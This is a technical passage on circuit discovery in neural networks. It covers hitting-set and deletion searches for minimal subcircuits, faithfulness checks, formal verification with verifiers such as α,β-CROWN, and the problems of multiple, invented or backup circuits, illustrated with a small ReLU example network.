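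The triangle network needs a second round. In the first, removing any one of v1, v2 or v3 makes the network fail, so the circuit needs at least three hidden neurons, but {v1, v2, v3} has no edge neurons and fails. The second round tests the ten remaining pairs, and all are blocking sets except v4 with edge neuron 34. Hitting every pair of edge neurons requires at least three of the four. Since v4 also forms a blocking set with each of the triangle's three edge neurons, the only smallest solution keeps those three and drops v4. Together with v1, v2, v3, the input and the output, they form the 8-neuron circuit, which takes 20 tests to find instead of 256.

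If the test isn't monotonic, the method can return a circuit that looks like a proven minimum but isn't. If we set removed neurons in the example network to 0, removing c or d alone breaks the output, so the algorithm records {c} and {d} as blocking sets. Neither is a blocking set, because {a} is sufficient without c or d. In the next round the algorithm also records {a, b} and returns a circuit such as {a, c, d}, with three neurons instead of one. This result is no better than that of a single pass of deletions.

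#### The three searches compared

Hadad and colleagues compared the hitting-set method, limited to blocking sets of up to three neurons, with binary search and a single pass of deletions. A circuit had to match the network across a region around the test inputs and withstand changes to the removed neurons' values. The hitting-set method was the slowest, and its answers gradually approached the minimum. Binary search was the fastest but gave the largest circuits.

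No circuit in the experiment was smaller than the hitting-set bound. Some circuits from the single pass matched the bound in size, and some of the hitting sets passed the test. If the test were monotonic, both kinds of circuit would be provably minimum. But the removed neurons all took their values from one shared input, so the test may not have been monotonic. The matching sizes are therefore encouraging, but they don't prove that the circuits are minimum.

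The lower bound is useful even when the algorithm doesn't find a circuit that passes. If the test is monotonic, a deletion pass returns 17 neurons and the bound is 15, then that circuit has at most two more neurons than the smallest one. We can then decide whether finding the minimum is worth the extra tests.

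## Checking a subcircuit against the network

When a search ends, we know only that its subcircuit passed one faithfulness test on the inputs the search used. Further checks can establish more, and it makes sense to run the quick ones first, because a subcircuit that fails on new inputs isn't worth hours of work on a formal proof.

### New inputs, at every size

The simplest check is to run the subcircuit on inputs that the search never used. If n such inputs are drawn independently from one source and the subcircuit agrees with the network on all of them, we can be 95% confident that it disagrees on fewer than about 3/n of the inputs from that source. For 300 inputs, that is about 1%. This bound doesn't apply to other kinds of input. If we use the new inputs to choose between several subcircuits, we need a further set to test the one we choose.

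Percentage agreement is hard to interpret without a baseline. In the example network with removed neurons set to 0, the empty subcircuit agrees with the network on three of the four inputs, so the baseline is 75%. All 20 insufficient subcircuits also score 75%.

Reporting agreement at every circuit size is also better than reporting it at one, because a single figure depends on where the search stopped. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) does this for 16 short story prompts, with circuits of 1 to 50 neurons. The median number of neurons needed to reproduce 95% of the full model's probability for the next word was 12, and for one prompt no circuit reached 95%. At 20 neurons the average was 101%. Values exceed 100% when the omitted neurons would, on balance, have lowered the probability, so an average near 100% can hide errors in both directions.

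A dip in the curve suggests that the network contains neurons that cancel each other out. If we add the example network's neurons in the order b, c, d, a, e, agreement rises from 75% to 100%, falls back to 75% when c is present without d, then returns to 100% and stays there.

### Random subcircuits of the same size

A subcircuit might match the network only because many subcircuits of its size do. Bayat Makou and colleagues compared each of their 75 copying circuits with 100 random sets of the same number of connections, and every circuit outperformed all 100 of its random sets.

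A circuit may also do no better than a random set of components. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) examines attention heads that help language models learn from examples in a prompt. In one test, keeping a random set of heads, or no heads at all, worked no worse than keeping the circuit. In another, the removed heads took their values from other prompts. The full model's margin of 0.55 fell by 0.28 when only the circuit's heads were kept, by 0.65 with a random set from the same layers, and by 0.69 with none. Drawing the random heads from the same layers matters because the circuit could otherwise do better only because of which layers its heads are in.

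This is usually easy in a large network, since most random sets contain nothing relevant to the task. In a tiny network it may be impossible. Two of the example network's five single-neuron subcircuits pass, so {a} can't beat 90% of them, even though it is a minimum.

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned the comparison into a statistical test. They drew 100 random circuits and counted how many were less faithful than the candidate. The candidate has to beat at least 96 of the 100 to show, at the 5% significance level, that it beats at least 90% of all such circuits.

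A harder version of the test used larger random circuits. Two circuits from GPT-2 Small, one for naming the person who receives an object and one for completing a date range with a later year, still beat random circuits containing 90% of the model's connections. Random circuits of that size are easier to beat than their size suggests, because they often leave out something the task needs. A random circuit's chance of doing as well as the circuit being tested roughly followed its chance of containing that whole circuit.

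### Removing neurons one at a time

To check a claim of local minimality, we remove each neuron from the subcircuit in turn, restoring it before the next test. Every removal should make the subcircuit fail. Recording an input on which each failure occurs lets someone else confirm it with one run. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (Somani, 2026) did this for a circuit of three connections that chooses the right closing quotation mark. Removing any one of the connections changed the answer on 640 of 1,280 prompts.

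The subcircuit {a, c, d} passes this check although {a} alone is enough, so showing that a subcircuit has minimum size still requires an exact search or a matching lower bound.

When the test measures a score instead of a decision, almost every removal changes the score, so we have to decide how much change counts. Shi and colleagues estimate this by adding a random path to the circuit, removing one of the new connections and measuring how much the score changes. They repeat this thousands of times to get a range of changes for presumably useless connections. They count a connection in the circuit as unnecessary if removing it changes the score no more than most of these removals did. The method assumes that the random paths are useless, and it needs a stricter significance level when it tests many connections, because some will look unnecessary by chance.

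Both GPT-2 circuits failed the test. Shi and colleagues could remove about half the connections in the date circuit and a fifth of those in the other with little effect on faithfulness. Researchers had found both circuits by hand and used them as the standard for judging automated searches.

### Removing the subcircuit from the network

The checks so far say little about whether the full network depends on the subcircuit. To find out, we remove the subcircuit and keep everything else. Arora and colleagues measure what remains as

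completeness = (m(M without C) - m(nothing kept)) / (m(M) - m(nothing kept)),

where m is the average score. Despite the name, a complete circuit gets 0, because no ability remains without it.

When removed neurons are set to zero in the example network, removing {a} gives 50%, and every decision stays correct because b takes over. Removing {a, b} gives 0%. Removing c gives -50%, worse than removing all five neurons, because nothing then cancels d's negative effect on the score. A large drop in the score after removing a neuron therefore doesn't prove that the neuron belongs in a small sufficient subcircuit.

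The same redundancy appears in trained models. On some prompts in *Sparse Transformer*, a small circuit reproduced the prediction, but removing the circuit left much of the prediction's probability. At 20 neurons, 14 of the 16 circuits reproduced at least 95% of the probability, but removing the circuit reduced the probability to a fifth or less for only 11. Removing 11 random neurons left 99.8% of the probability.

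After a circuit is removed, the right baseline for the remaining network's score may also differ from 0. *Query Circuits* (2025) reports that on two multiple-choice benchmarks, the remaining network scored about 0.1 to 0.2, as did random circuits. A score of 0.15 on those benchmarks therefore doesn't show that the circuit missed anything.

### A second removal rule

A subcircuit that passes when the removed neurons are set to zero may fail when they take other values. For example, {a} passes when they are set to zero or to their means, but fails on 3 of the 16 pairs of inputs when they take their values from another input. The subcircuit {a, b} passes under all three rules.

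The choice of replacement values also affects checks of necessity. When Shi and colleagues used values from altered prompts, removing either GPT-2 circuit did more damage than removing the entire model. This odd result disappeared when they used zeros. They conclude that the damage caused by removing a circuit is not enough to judge it by.

Agreement under two rules is good evidence that the result doesn't come from one arbitrary choice of values, but it doesn't show what would happen under a third rule. Bayat Makou and colleagues treat the score obtained with values from other inputs as an upper limit on how well a circuit works alone, so a result obtained only under that rule may be too favourable.

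### When passing means finding no fault

Shi and colleagues also proposed two stricter tests. The equivalence test checks whether the circuit and the network are about equally likely to score higher on a random example, counting a chance between 40% and 60% as equal. The independence test removes the circuit and checks whether the scores of the remaining network still carry any information about the full network's scores. The table also includes the minimality test described above.

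| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two that a compiler built into a model | pass | pass | pass |
| Repeating a sequence, small transformer | fail | pass | pass |
| Argument names in code comments, small transformer | fail | fail | pass |
| Person who receives an object, GPT-2 Small | fail | fail | fail |
| Later year in a date range, GPT-2 Small | fail | fail | fail |

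The compiled circuits have a known correct structure, so it is reassuring that they passed. But all three tests start by assuming that the circuit is good, and a pass means only that there was too little evidence to reject that assumption. With few enough examples, a bad circuit would also pass. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure how often the equivalence and independence tests miss a real fault.

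The equivalence test counts how often the circuit scores higher than the network, not by how much, so a circuit whose scores were far too high on half the examples and far too low on the rest would pass. Ties also need separate treatment, because an exact copy of the network never scores higher and would fail the test if the formula were taken literally.

### Proof over a continuous region

No list of inputs can cover every small change to an image. Hadad and colleagues cover them all by placing the network M and the subcircuit C side by side as one larger network. They call this a siamese encoding. Both halves receive the same input z, and the combined network outputs both sets of scores. A verifier, a program that proves statements about a network's outputs over a whole region, then tries to prove that

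|C(z) - M(z)| ≤ δ for every z within ε of a test input.

"Within ε" means that no single input value changes by more than ε. The removed neurons stay at fixed values such as 0. The verifier can return a proof, return an input that breaks the bound, or run out of time.

If the inputs to the example network can vary continuously and δ = 1, {a} passes at (1,1) but fails in every region around it, however small. Near (1,1), c and d still cancel and e is still 0, so the scores of {a} and the network differ by exactly b = x1 + x2 - 1. This difference is 1 at (1,1) and grows as the inputs rise, reaching 1.2 when both rise by 0.1. If we compare decisions instead of scores, {a} matches the network within 0.125 of each of the four original inputs. Any larger region around (1,0) contains points where the network outputs 1 and {a} outputs 0.

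A verifier has to derive such bounds without trying every point. The crudest way is to compute a range for each neuron and combine the ranges. With ε = 0.1 around (1,1), a and b lie between 0.8 and 1.2, and c and d between 0.9 and 1.1. Treating the four neurons as unrelated gives a range of -0.2 to 2.2 for the difference, which actually lies between 0.8 and 1.2. Better verifiers express each neuron as a linear function of the inputs, so c and d cancel and the bound is exact.

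This is harder where a ReLU can be on or off. Around (1,0), x1 + x2 - 1 can be positive or negative, so the verifier must either accept a looser bound for a and b or split the region into cases. Each such neuron can double the number of cases, so proofs can take a long time.

#### Varying the removed values

To certify patching robustness, Hadad and colleagues give the two halves different inputs. The subcircuit's input x stays fixed, while the network's input z ranges over a region around x. Extra connections copy the removed neurons' values from the network half into the subcircuit half. The verifier then tries to prove that the subcircuit's scores stay within δ of the precomputed M(x). To vary the input and the removed values at the same time, they use three copies, one of which only supplies the removed values.

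A small region can make this certificate almost worthless. In the example network with ε = 0.1, the error around any of the four inputs is at most 0.2 for {a} and at most 0.4 for the empty subcircuit. With δ = 0.4, the verifier would therefore certify the empty subcircuit. We should check that the empty subcircuit fails verification with the same ε and δ before relying on any proof.

### What certification cost on a small MLP

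Hadad and colleagues tested both kinds of proof on the network they trained to classify handwritten digits from MNIST. According to their appendix, it is a plain MLP with 784 inputs, ReLU layers of 13 and 11 neurons, and 10 outputs. It classifies 95.2% of test images correctly. The paper gives the number of removable neurons as 31, but the ReLU and output layers add up to 34, the figure it uses elsewhere in the appendix.

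That total includes the output neurons. The main tests compare only the correct digit's score, so the other nine outputs can't affect the results, and at most 25 neurons can. The sizes below count both hidden and output neurons.

For each of 100 groups of three images of the same digit, two searches made one pass of single deletions, starting from the last layer. The ordinary search tested each candidate on the three images. The certified search required a proof that held for every image within 0.01 of them, with up to 45 seconds per proof. The verifier then checked whether the ordinary circuits were robust over the same region.

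| What varies in the proof | Search | Neurons | Time | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input, δ = 2 | Three images, zeros | 12.6 | 0.3 s | 19.2% |
| Input, δ = 2 | Certified, zeros | 15.8 | 612 s | 100% |
| Removed values, δ = 0.5 | Three images, zeros | 20.0 | 0.1 s | 58.0% |
| Removed values, δ = 0.5 | Three images, means | 19.2 | under 0.1 s | 55.7% |
| Removed values, δ = 0.5 | Certified | 17.0 | 715 s | 100% |

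The certified circuits are 100% robust by construction, so the informative results are their size and the time needed to find them. When the input varied, certification added about three neurons and multiplied the running time by about 2,000. The certified circuits contained most of the neurons in the ordinary ones. On average, a certified circuit included 4.1 neurons that were not in the ordinary circuit and omitted 0.8 that were.

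The low score of 19.2% comes from an ordinary search that looked at only three images. A search that also tested slightly altered copies would be a fairer comparison. The result also depends heavily on the region and the criterion. With ε halved to 0.005, 46% of the ordinary circuits were robust, and with ε at 0.05 none were. When the test required only that the correct digit keep half its lead over the runner-up, 73% of the ordinary circuits were robust, and they had 5.2 neurons compared with 12.0 for the certified circuits.

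Time limits also affect the figures. The robustness percentages exclude circuits on which the verifier ran out of time, which made up 1% of cases when the input varied and 12% when the removed values varied. At ε = 0.05, the certified circuits averaged 28.8 neurons, although only 25 can affect the measured score. The search must therefore have kept some unnecessary neurons, probably because the verifier couldn't finish proving they were safe to remove.

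Hadad and colleagues saw a similar pattern in three convolutional networks, where they removed whole filters instead of neurons. Between 9.5% and 46.5% of the ordinary circuits were robust when the input varied.

### Certifying that the search is stable

A proof about one subcircuit doesn't tell us whether slightly different examples would have led the search to another. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, certify this kind of stability instead. Their method works with any search:

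1. Make 1,000 reduced copies of the dataset, deleting each example with probability p.
2. Run the search on every copy.
3. Keep a neuron or connection if it is almost certain that more than a share τ of such runs would select it.

The guarantee covers up to r changes to the original dataset, where each change adds, deletes or replaces one example, and

r = log(1.5 - τ) / log p, rounded down.

Suppose someone changes r examples. With probability p^r, a reduced copy contains none of them, and the search runs as before. The share of runs that select a neuron can therefore fall by at most 1 - p^r. If the share started above τ, it stays above one half as long as p^r is at least 1.5 - τ. With τ = 0.95, the largest r that meets this condition is 1 for p = 0.6 and 59 for p = 0.99.

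Anani and colleagues describe this as a guarantee that the certified circuit stays the same, but their proof shows only that each kept part still gets a majority of the votes. Suppose a search selects a neuron unless one unusual image is present. Without that image, the neuron gets every vote. Adding the image lowers its share to 60% when p = 0.6. That is still a majority but is below the 95% threshold, so running the whole procedure again would drop the neuron.

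The method was tested on image classifiers and GPT-2 Small. The table compares each type of circuit at the size where it was most accurate. Size is the share of the network's channels or connections that the circuit includes.

| Task | Full network, accuracy | Ordinary circuit, accuracy and size | Certified circuit, accuracy and size |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs, ResNet-101 | 78% | 83%, 70% | 95%, 34% |
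| Photographs chosen to fool classifiers, ResNet-101 | 7% | 60%, 40% | 94%, 34% |
| Person who receives an object, GPT-2 Small | 100% | 100%, 30% | 100%, 13% |
| Later year in a date range, GPT-2 Small | 100% | 100%, 4% | 100%, 1% |

The certified circuits are much smaller. The procedure reuses the scores for each image, so it takes only about 2.4 times as long as one ordinary search. But the image results are not evidence of sufficiency, because a circuit that is right on 94% of photographs where the network is right on 7% is not reproducing the network. Each test set also contains only images of the circuit's own class, so a circuit that always answered "crocodile" would score 100% on the crocodile test set.

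The guarantee for images covers only one change to a set of 50. The guarantees for the language circuits have much larger radii, up to 59, but with 100 prompts and a deletion rate of 99%, each run uses only one prompt on average.

Anani and colleagues did not test a plain MLP, though their method could be applied to one. It might then leave out both copies of a duplicated neuron. If a search on the example network selected a in half the runs and b in the other half, neither would reach the threshold, and the certified circuit would contain no neuron that detects AND. A stable result still has to pass the faithfulness test.

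### How far verifiers reach

*Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (2026) notes that verifying a neural network is NP-hard in general, although the tools have improved quickly. It describes α,β-CROWN, the verifier that Hadad and colleagues used, as the state of the art. The verifier also won the 2025 edition of the field's annual competition.

The competition's benchmarks show what the tools attempt. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, list fully connected image classifiers with 575,000 and 1.1 million parameters, but the vision transformers have only two or three layers and fewer than 80,000 parameters. The largest network has 138 million parameters, and some of its tasks change only a single pixel. A network can be listed even if no tool succeeds on it, and a tool that runs out of time scores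 zero.

Checking a subcircuit gets harder with the size of the input region as well as the number of parameters, because a larger region leaves more ReLUs that can be either on or off. Comparing the subcircuit with its network also requires at least two copies of the network. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) concludes that proof-based circuit methods still work only on small models. It adds that a proof certifies the circuit that was found but doesn't show that it is the only correct one.

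Somani got a proof at the scale of GPT-2 by changing the model. Ordinary circuits from the search were nearly exact but made mistakes on new prompts, and for one task an exact circuit needed all 144 attention heads. Somani then removed the model's normalisation steps, replaced the attention heads in the circuit with short programs, and retrained a few weights. The resulting three-connection circuit passed every check on 1,280 prompts in 67 seconds. The proof applies to the altered model and those prompts, and it assumes exact arithmetic, whereas computers round numbers.

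A plain ReLU MLP needs no such alterations, because its parts are already piecewise linear. Proof over small regions is practical for a network with a few dozen neurons. With thousands of neurons, it may be realistic to check the final subcircuit once, but not every step of a deletion search.

### A reporting checklist

These entries apply to the specification that fixed the units, inputs, removal rule and tolerance. The right-hand column gives the results for {a} with removed neurons set to 0.

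| What to report | {a} in the example network |
|---|---|
| Agreement on inputs the search did not use, and how many there were | 4 of 4; these are all the inputs, so none are held back |
| Agreement of the empty subcircuit | 3 of 4 |
| Best agreement at each size | 75% with no neurons, 100% from one neuron up |
| Random subcircuits of the same size that pass | 2 of 5 |
| Grade of minimality, and how it was confirmed | Minimum; the empty subcircuit fails |
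| Effect of removing it from the full network | No decision changes; 50% of the score remains |
| Result under a second removal rule | Passes with means; fails on 3 of 16 pairs with values from another input |
| Region and criterion of any proof | Same decision within 0.125 of each input |
| Proofs that ran out of time | None; worked out by hand |
| Results of repeated searches | {b} is equally small and also passes |

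## When a subcircuit passes and still misleads

The subcircuit {a} reproduces the example network's output on all four inputs, and no smaller one does. But it is a poor description of the network because it omits the duplicate b and the cancelling pair c and d. Subcircuits of real networks can mislead in the same ways, and in others that the example is too simple to show.

### Several answers to one search

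A search that returns {a} could equally have returned {b}. Since a and b are duplicates, both results support the same explanation of how the network works, but other alternatives may support different explanations.

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, counted the alternative circuits in MLPs small enough that every circuit could be tested. They trained one network, with two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each and one output, to compute XOR. They then ran every possible combination of its neurons and connections with everything else removed, and found 85 circuits that made no errors.

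They then tried to read each circuit as a logic diagram by assigning every neuron a gate that fitted its values. Many neurons allow more than one reading. For example, ReLU(x1 + x2) takes the values 0, 1 and 2 on binary inputs. The neuron computes OR if we count every value above 0.5 as a 1, and AND if we count only values above 1.5. The circuits had an average of 535.8 consistent readings each, or more than 45,000 in total.

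These counts exaggerate the disagreement. They count circuits with unneeded parts separately, and such circuits make up 10 of the 12 sufficient subcircuits in the example network. The OR and AND readings also both simplify a neuron that takes three values, and a description that gave all three would replace them.

Méloux and colleagues also started from a formula for XOR and looked for neurons that behaved like its intermediate steps, even with values swapped in from other inputs. They tried two different formulas, and both fitted the network perfectly. So we can't always determine which formula a network uses, even by intervening on its neurons.

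When the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, excluding circuits that kept more than 70% of the network. No network had exactly one reading. Training a network on up to four logic gates at once reduced the number, perhaps because it left the network less spare capacity. In a larger MLP that tells handwritten 0s from 1s, the last few small layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

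#### Alternatives in language models

Nobody can list every circuit in a language model, but we can search for alternatives. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* trains a mask to find one circuit, then trains another with a penalty for reusing the same connections. On the task of naming the person who receives an object, this method found two circuits in GPT-2, with 1,158 and 1,289 connections. Both were right every time, yet they shared only 96 connections, about twice as many as expected by chance. Removing either one from the model cut accuracy to about 46%, so the model was using both. After 20 such searches, only 11 connections appeared in every circuit.

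Different circuits for the same task can lead to contradictory conclusions. *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) ran 15,840 combinations of published search settings on one task in GPT-2 Small. It used a fixed rule to turn each circuit into a statement about which layers contribute most and how many components are involved. Of the 7,561 combinations that produced a circuit, two chosen at random gave different statements 73% of the time. The most common statement was that the early layers contribute most, and the next most common was that the late layers do.

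Some of that variation comes from circuit size, which ranged from 10 to 10,000 connections. When Mahale compared only circuits of equal size and looked only at the layers, the statements differed for 27% of pairs, compared with 38% for random circuits. The circuits therefore give some information about where the behaviour is, but a single search is weak evidence for a claim about its location.

The choice of unit can also make a circuit misleading. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* found that circuits made of single neurons differ between tasks, as they should, but also between examples of the same task. Circuits made of larger components differ too little between tasks, with much the same MLP blocks appearing for every task.

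Even a small group of neurons can also contain alternative sufficient subsets. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) asked small language models questions such as who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*. Copying in the values of 12 neurons from the simpler question of who the main character is changed the answer from "Scar" to "Simba". Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of the 12. In one model, four neurons were enough to change this answer. Across three models, the full group changed the answer to 28 questions. For 17 of those questions, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change the answer.

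Such pairs were much more common when the model had only a small preference for the right answer (13 of 15 questions) than when it had a large one (4 of 13). Yavuz chose the cutoff after seeing some of the results, so the comparison is exploratory. It makes sense that more groups of neurons can tip a close decision, which is a reason to report the model's original margin.

#### Narrowing the choice

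A stricter test leaves fewer alternatives. If a subcircuit of the example network has to match the score z exactly, {a, b} is the only smallest answer. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* found a similar effect when it trained masks from different random starts. The two least similar circuits shared 34% of their connections when the masks had to match the model's probabilities for every possible next word, but 6% when only the right answer mattered. The paper attributes the extra stability to connections that help with the rest of the output and not with the task, so a stricter test may give more stable results while measuring something slightly different.

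Reporting several circuits also helps. After finding one, we can exclude its neurons and search again, repeating this until the search fails. In the example network this gives {a}, then {b}, then nothing, which reveals the redundancy in three searches. Counting every sufficient subcircuit is intractable in general, but a few dissimilar ones are enough to show that the first was not unique. Testing each circuit on the others' inputs can show whether they share one mechanism, as it did for Bayat Makou and colleagues.

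### Behaviour that the search creates

The example network outputs 0 on the input (1,0), so it does not copy x1. But a search for a subcircuit that copies x1 can still find {c}, which does so perfectly. Of the 32 subcircuits, 12 compute AND, 8 copy x1 and 12 always output 0. Choosing which neurons to remove is a way of programming the network, and a large network can be programmed in far more ways than this small one.

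This can happen with language models as well. In February 2026, a replication of the work on weight-sparse transformers by Gao and colleagues pruned similar models for three simple language tasks. As in the original, the sparse models usually had smaller circuits than dense ones, and the circuits looked interpretable. But four results suggested that the circuits didn't describe what the models were doing:

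- Pruning worked on a nonsense task. The models had learned to follow a man's name with "he" and a woman's with "she". When the targets were "is" and "when" instead, pruning still found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95% of the time. The real task needed about 10.
- A circuit for the real task left out an important step. In the full model, one attention head looks back from the last word to the name. In the circuit, the same head gave every word equal weight, and it worked only because the nodes left in the circuit barely responded to anything except names.
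- Some nodes changed their meaning. One node responded to questions in the pruned model but not in the original.
- Circuits failed on new inputs where the model succeeded. The prompts had the form "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", and the next word should refer to the first person. During pruning, the two people were always of opposite sexes, so a circuit could also succeed by choosing the pronoun that didn't fit the second name. Many of the 77 successful runs found this shortcut and were almost always wrong when both people were of the same sex. The full model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 0.81 on those prompts.

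Gao and colleagues set removed nodes to their mean values, but the replication set them to zero because this gave smaller circuits. The pronoun task took 10 nodes with zeros and about 100 with means. The four results therefore count most directly against pruning with zeros, and the circuits that Gao and colleagues published may be more faithful. The replication concluded that researchers shouldn't judge a method only by how small its circuits are at a given accuracy.

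Part of the gain with zeros came from transformers rescaling their internal values before the output, which plain MLPs don't do. This rescaling makes a weak signal from a few remaining nodes strong. When the replication fixed the scale at its original level, the circuits became much larger.

#### Masks on random weights

A mask can create behaviour even in an untrained network. *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?* (2019) describes an experiment by Zhou and colleagues, who left a network's weights at their random starting values and trained only a mask. The masked network correctly classified 65.4% of images in CIFAR-10, a set of photographs in ten classes. The paper's own method matched the performance of an ordinary trained network.

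According to *Slot Machines* (2021), the same 2019 work also showed that a masked ResNet-50 (a large image classifier) with random weights could match a smaller trained classifier on the harder ImageNet photographs. *Supermasks in Superposition* (2020) used one set of random weights for thousands of tasks, with a different mask for each.

One reply to this evidence is that the search is like sorting through scrap metal. If we look at enough random pieces, we will eventually find one that works as a screw, and we can still learn from its shape what a screw is for. In the masking experiments the weights are never trained, so all the learning is in the choice of parts. The reply at first described these results as a case of the lottery ticket hypothesis, but that hypothesis is about small parts of large untrained networks that would learn well if trained alone.

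The reply is right that a part found in this way can be informative. In the example network, {c} shows that the hidden layer contains a copy of x1. The nonsense circuit probably made use of a real signal for whether a name was a man's or a woman's, since the model needed one to choose pronouns, but the circuit was wrong about how the model used that signal. Good performance by a part on its own shows that it can do a task, but an explanation of a trained network also has to show that the network uses the part to do it.

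A search can choose from far more sets of nodes than there are patterns of answers to match. There are about 2.6 × 10^23 ways to choose 10 nodes from 1,000. The pronoun task used ten names, so if each name has two possible answers, there are only 1,024 patterns of answers. Most sets of nodes won't work, but the search only has to find one that does.

This suggests running the same search, as a control, for made-up tasks or on an untrained copy of the network, and comparing the circuit sizes. If the real task needs a much smaller circuit, training has probably built something for it. The replication's result of 10 nodes against 30 is modest evidence of this kind.

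#### Comparing internal values

A test against the network's own outputs would have rejected the nonsense circuit, since the model doesn't output "is" after a man's name. The test might still miss nodes whose meaning has changed, because the final outputs can still match.

We can catch those by running the subcircuit and the network on the same inputs and comparing the value of every kept neuron. With one hidden layer the values always match, because each neuron takes the inputs directly, but in a deeper network they may not. Suppose we add a second hidden layer to the example network, with a neuron f = ReLU(c - d). In the full network f is always 0, so it does nothing. If we remove d and keep c, f becomes a copy of x1, and a subcircuit could rely on it.

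Checking that a circuit contains the neurons that matter most is less conclusive. The replication listed the 20 nodes whose individual removal did the most harm, and every circuit it examined lacked many of them. But the missing nodes often had no clear meaning and may just have kept later values in their normal range, as a bias would.

Yavuz found a clear case of neurons that act like a bias. Setting 12 neurons in a small language model to zero reduced its preference for the right answer to questions about capital cities by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons had almost no effect. But replacing the 12 neurons' values with those from other questions also had almost no effect, because the values hardly changed between questions. A search that uses zeros would tend to keep such neurons, though they carry no information about which city is right. A search can detect them by taking replacement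 values from other examples of the same task.

#### Removing every combination

The subcircuit {a} works when the removed parts are set to zero only because c and d are both removed. In a large network, a search can find similar subcircuits by removing parts that matter but happen to offset one another. Bushnaq and colleagues guard against this by requiring that unneeded parts be removable in any combination. A part that can be removed only together with another then counts as needed.

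Under this rule {a} fails, because leaving c in gives the wrong output on (1,0). The smallest subcircuits of the example network that pass are {a, c, d} and {b, c, d}. A single sweep of deletions gives the same two. Both include the cancelling pair, c and d, which {a} omits.

With k removable parts outside the circuit, there are 2^k combinations of parts to remove, too many to test in a large network. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) therefore removes a random amount of each part. Bushnaq and colleagues use an adversary that follows the gradient towards the most damaging combination.

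Their own decomposition of a small language model held up only against a weak adversary. The KL divergence from the original model was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching for a bad combination, 3.8 after 80 steps, and 25 after 160. They don't think complete robustness is the right goal. A powerful adversary can break even a good circuit by tuning the unneeded parts to the noise in each input, so they restricted it to one choice for each batch of 128 passages. For an MLP, it would be reasonable to start with random combinations and then try a restricted adversary on the final subcircuit.

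### Backup parts that minimality leaves out

If components a and b can each produce the same behaviour, a search for the smallest subcircuit will drop b once it has kept a. That is correct if we only want to reproduce the output, but anyone who plans to disable the behaviour, or to predict what happens when a fails, needs to know about b.

*All Circuits Lead to Rome* reports that a three-connection circuit in GPT-2 named the right person 86.7% of the time. Removing any one of the three connections from the full model left accuracy at 99.8% or more, but removing any two cut it to about 31%. Testing the connections one at a time would have suggested that none of them mattered.

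We could find backups by testing pairs of parts, as described for deletion searches, but there are many pairs. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* instead finds them by intervening in two directions. In the usual direction, called noising, we run the network on a normal input and replace one part's value with its value on an altered input. In denoising, we run the network on the altered input and restore one part's normal value.

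Noising one part of an OR gate changes nothing, but restoring one part is enough to bring back the normal output. With an AND gate, noising one part disrupts the output, and restoring only one part doesn't bring it back.

| Noising has an effect | Denoising has an effect | Relationship |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | AND: all the parts are needed |
| No | Yes | OR: any one part is enough |
| Yes | Yes | Additive: each part contributes separately |

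In the example network, with (1,1) as the normal input and (1,0) as the altered one, noising a lowers the score from 1.5 to 0.5, so the output stays at 1. Denoising a raises the score from -0.5 to 0.5, so the output changes from 0 to 1. The same is true of b. The other neurons have the same values on both inputs, so noising or denoising them has no effect. The method therefore returns {a, b} and labels it an OR gate, a relationship that the subcircuit {a} leaves out.

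The method's result depends on the choice of altered input. With (0,0) instead, c has an effect in both directions and d has none in either, so the method returns {a, b, c}, which isn't sufficient. The paper states that its three relationships don't cover every case and gives XOR as an exception. Cancelling pairs are another exception.

The same analysis explains why ordinary searches leave out backups. The smallest set that reproduces the output contains every AND and additive part but only one part from each OR gate. Disabling the behaviour takes every part of each OR gate but only one part of each AND gate, so the smallest set for one purpose can't be relied on for the other.

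*Rethinking Circuit Completeness* tested the combined method on three tasks in GPT-2 Small, using a deletion search, a gradient ranking and learned masks. At the same number of connections, the combined method's circuits reproduced the output about as well as ordinary circuits, and removing them from the model did noticeably more damage than removing ordinary ones. The combined method's circuits also varied less between runs. For learned masks with 1,000 connections, the average number of differences between two runs fell by about 90 on the task of naming a person. In the circuits the paper examined, the parts of an OR gate almost always did the same kind of job, which is expected if they back each other up.

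The extra computation is modest, since each test needs one run in each direction. The two searches should return circuits of about the same size, because otherwise the method labels some additive parts as AND or OR. For an MLP, a practical compromise is to report the smallest sufficient subcircuit and list the backups for each of its neurons.

### Small networks that nobody can explain

Even a subcircuit with no rivals, no invented behaviour and no missing backups may be hard to understand. *AlgZoo* (Hilton, 2026) presents networks from the Alignment Research Center (ARC) that have 8 to 1,408 parameters. The largest one that ARC believes it more or less fully understands has 32 parameters. ARC has not managed to fully understand the next largest one it studied in depth, which has 432.

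Both are recurrent networks that find the position of the second-largest number in a sequence. They read one number at a time and apply the same weights at every step, so over ten steps each works like a ten-layer ReLU network with repeated weights. The 32-parameter network has four hidden neurons, reads three numbers and is right 98.5% of the time. The other has 16 hidden neurons, reads ten numbers and is right 95.3% of the time.

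ARC's standard for understanding a network is that an explanation must let you estimate its accuracy from its weights, without testing it on examples. For a network with 10 parameters that takes two numbers as input, the researchers divided the possible inputs into regions where the output is a linear function, and calculated an error rate of about 1 in 13,000. Measuring that rate by testing would have taken tens of thousands of examples. But the number of regions can grow exponentially with depth, so this approach isn't practical for the 432-parameter network.

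The researchers did find recognisable parts in that network. Several neurons track the largest number so far, in some cases with one position left out. They extended this idea to 22 neurons and built a network by hand that is right 99% of the time. But they couldn't use their partial account of the trained network to estimate its accuracy as well as random testing does.

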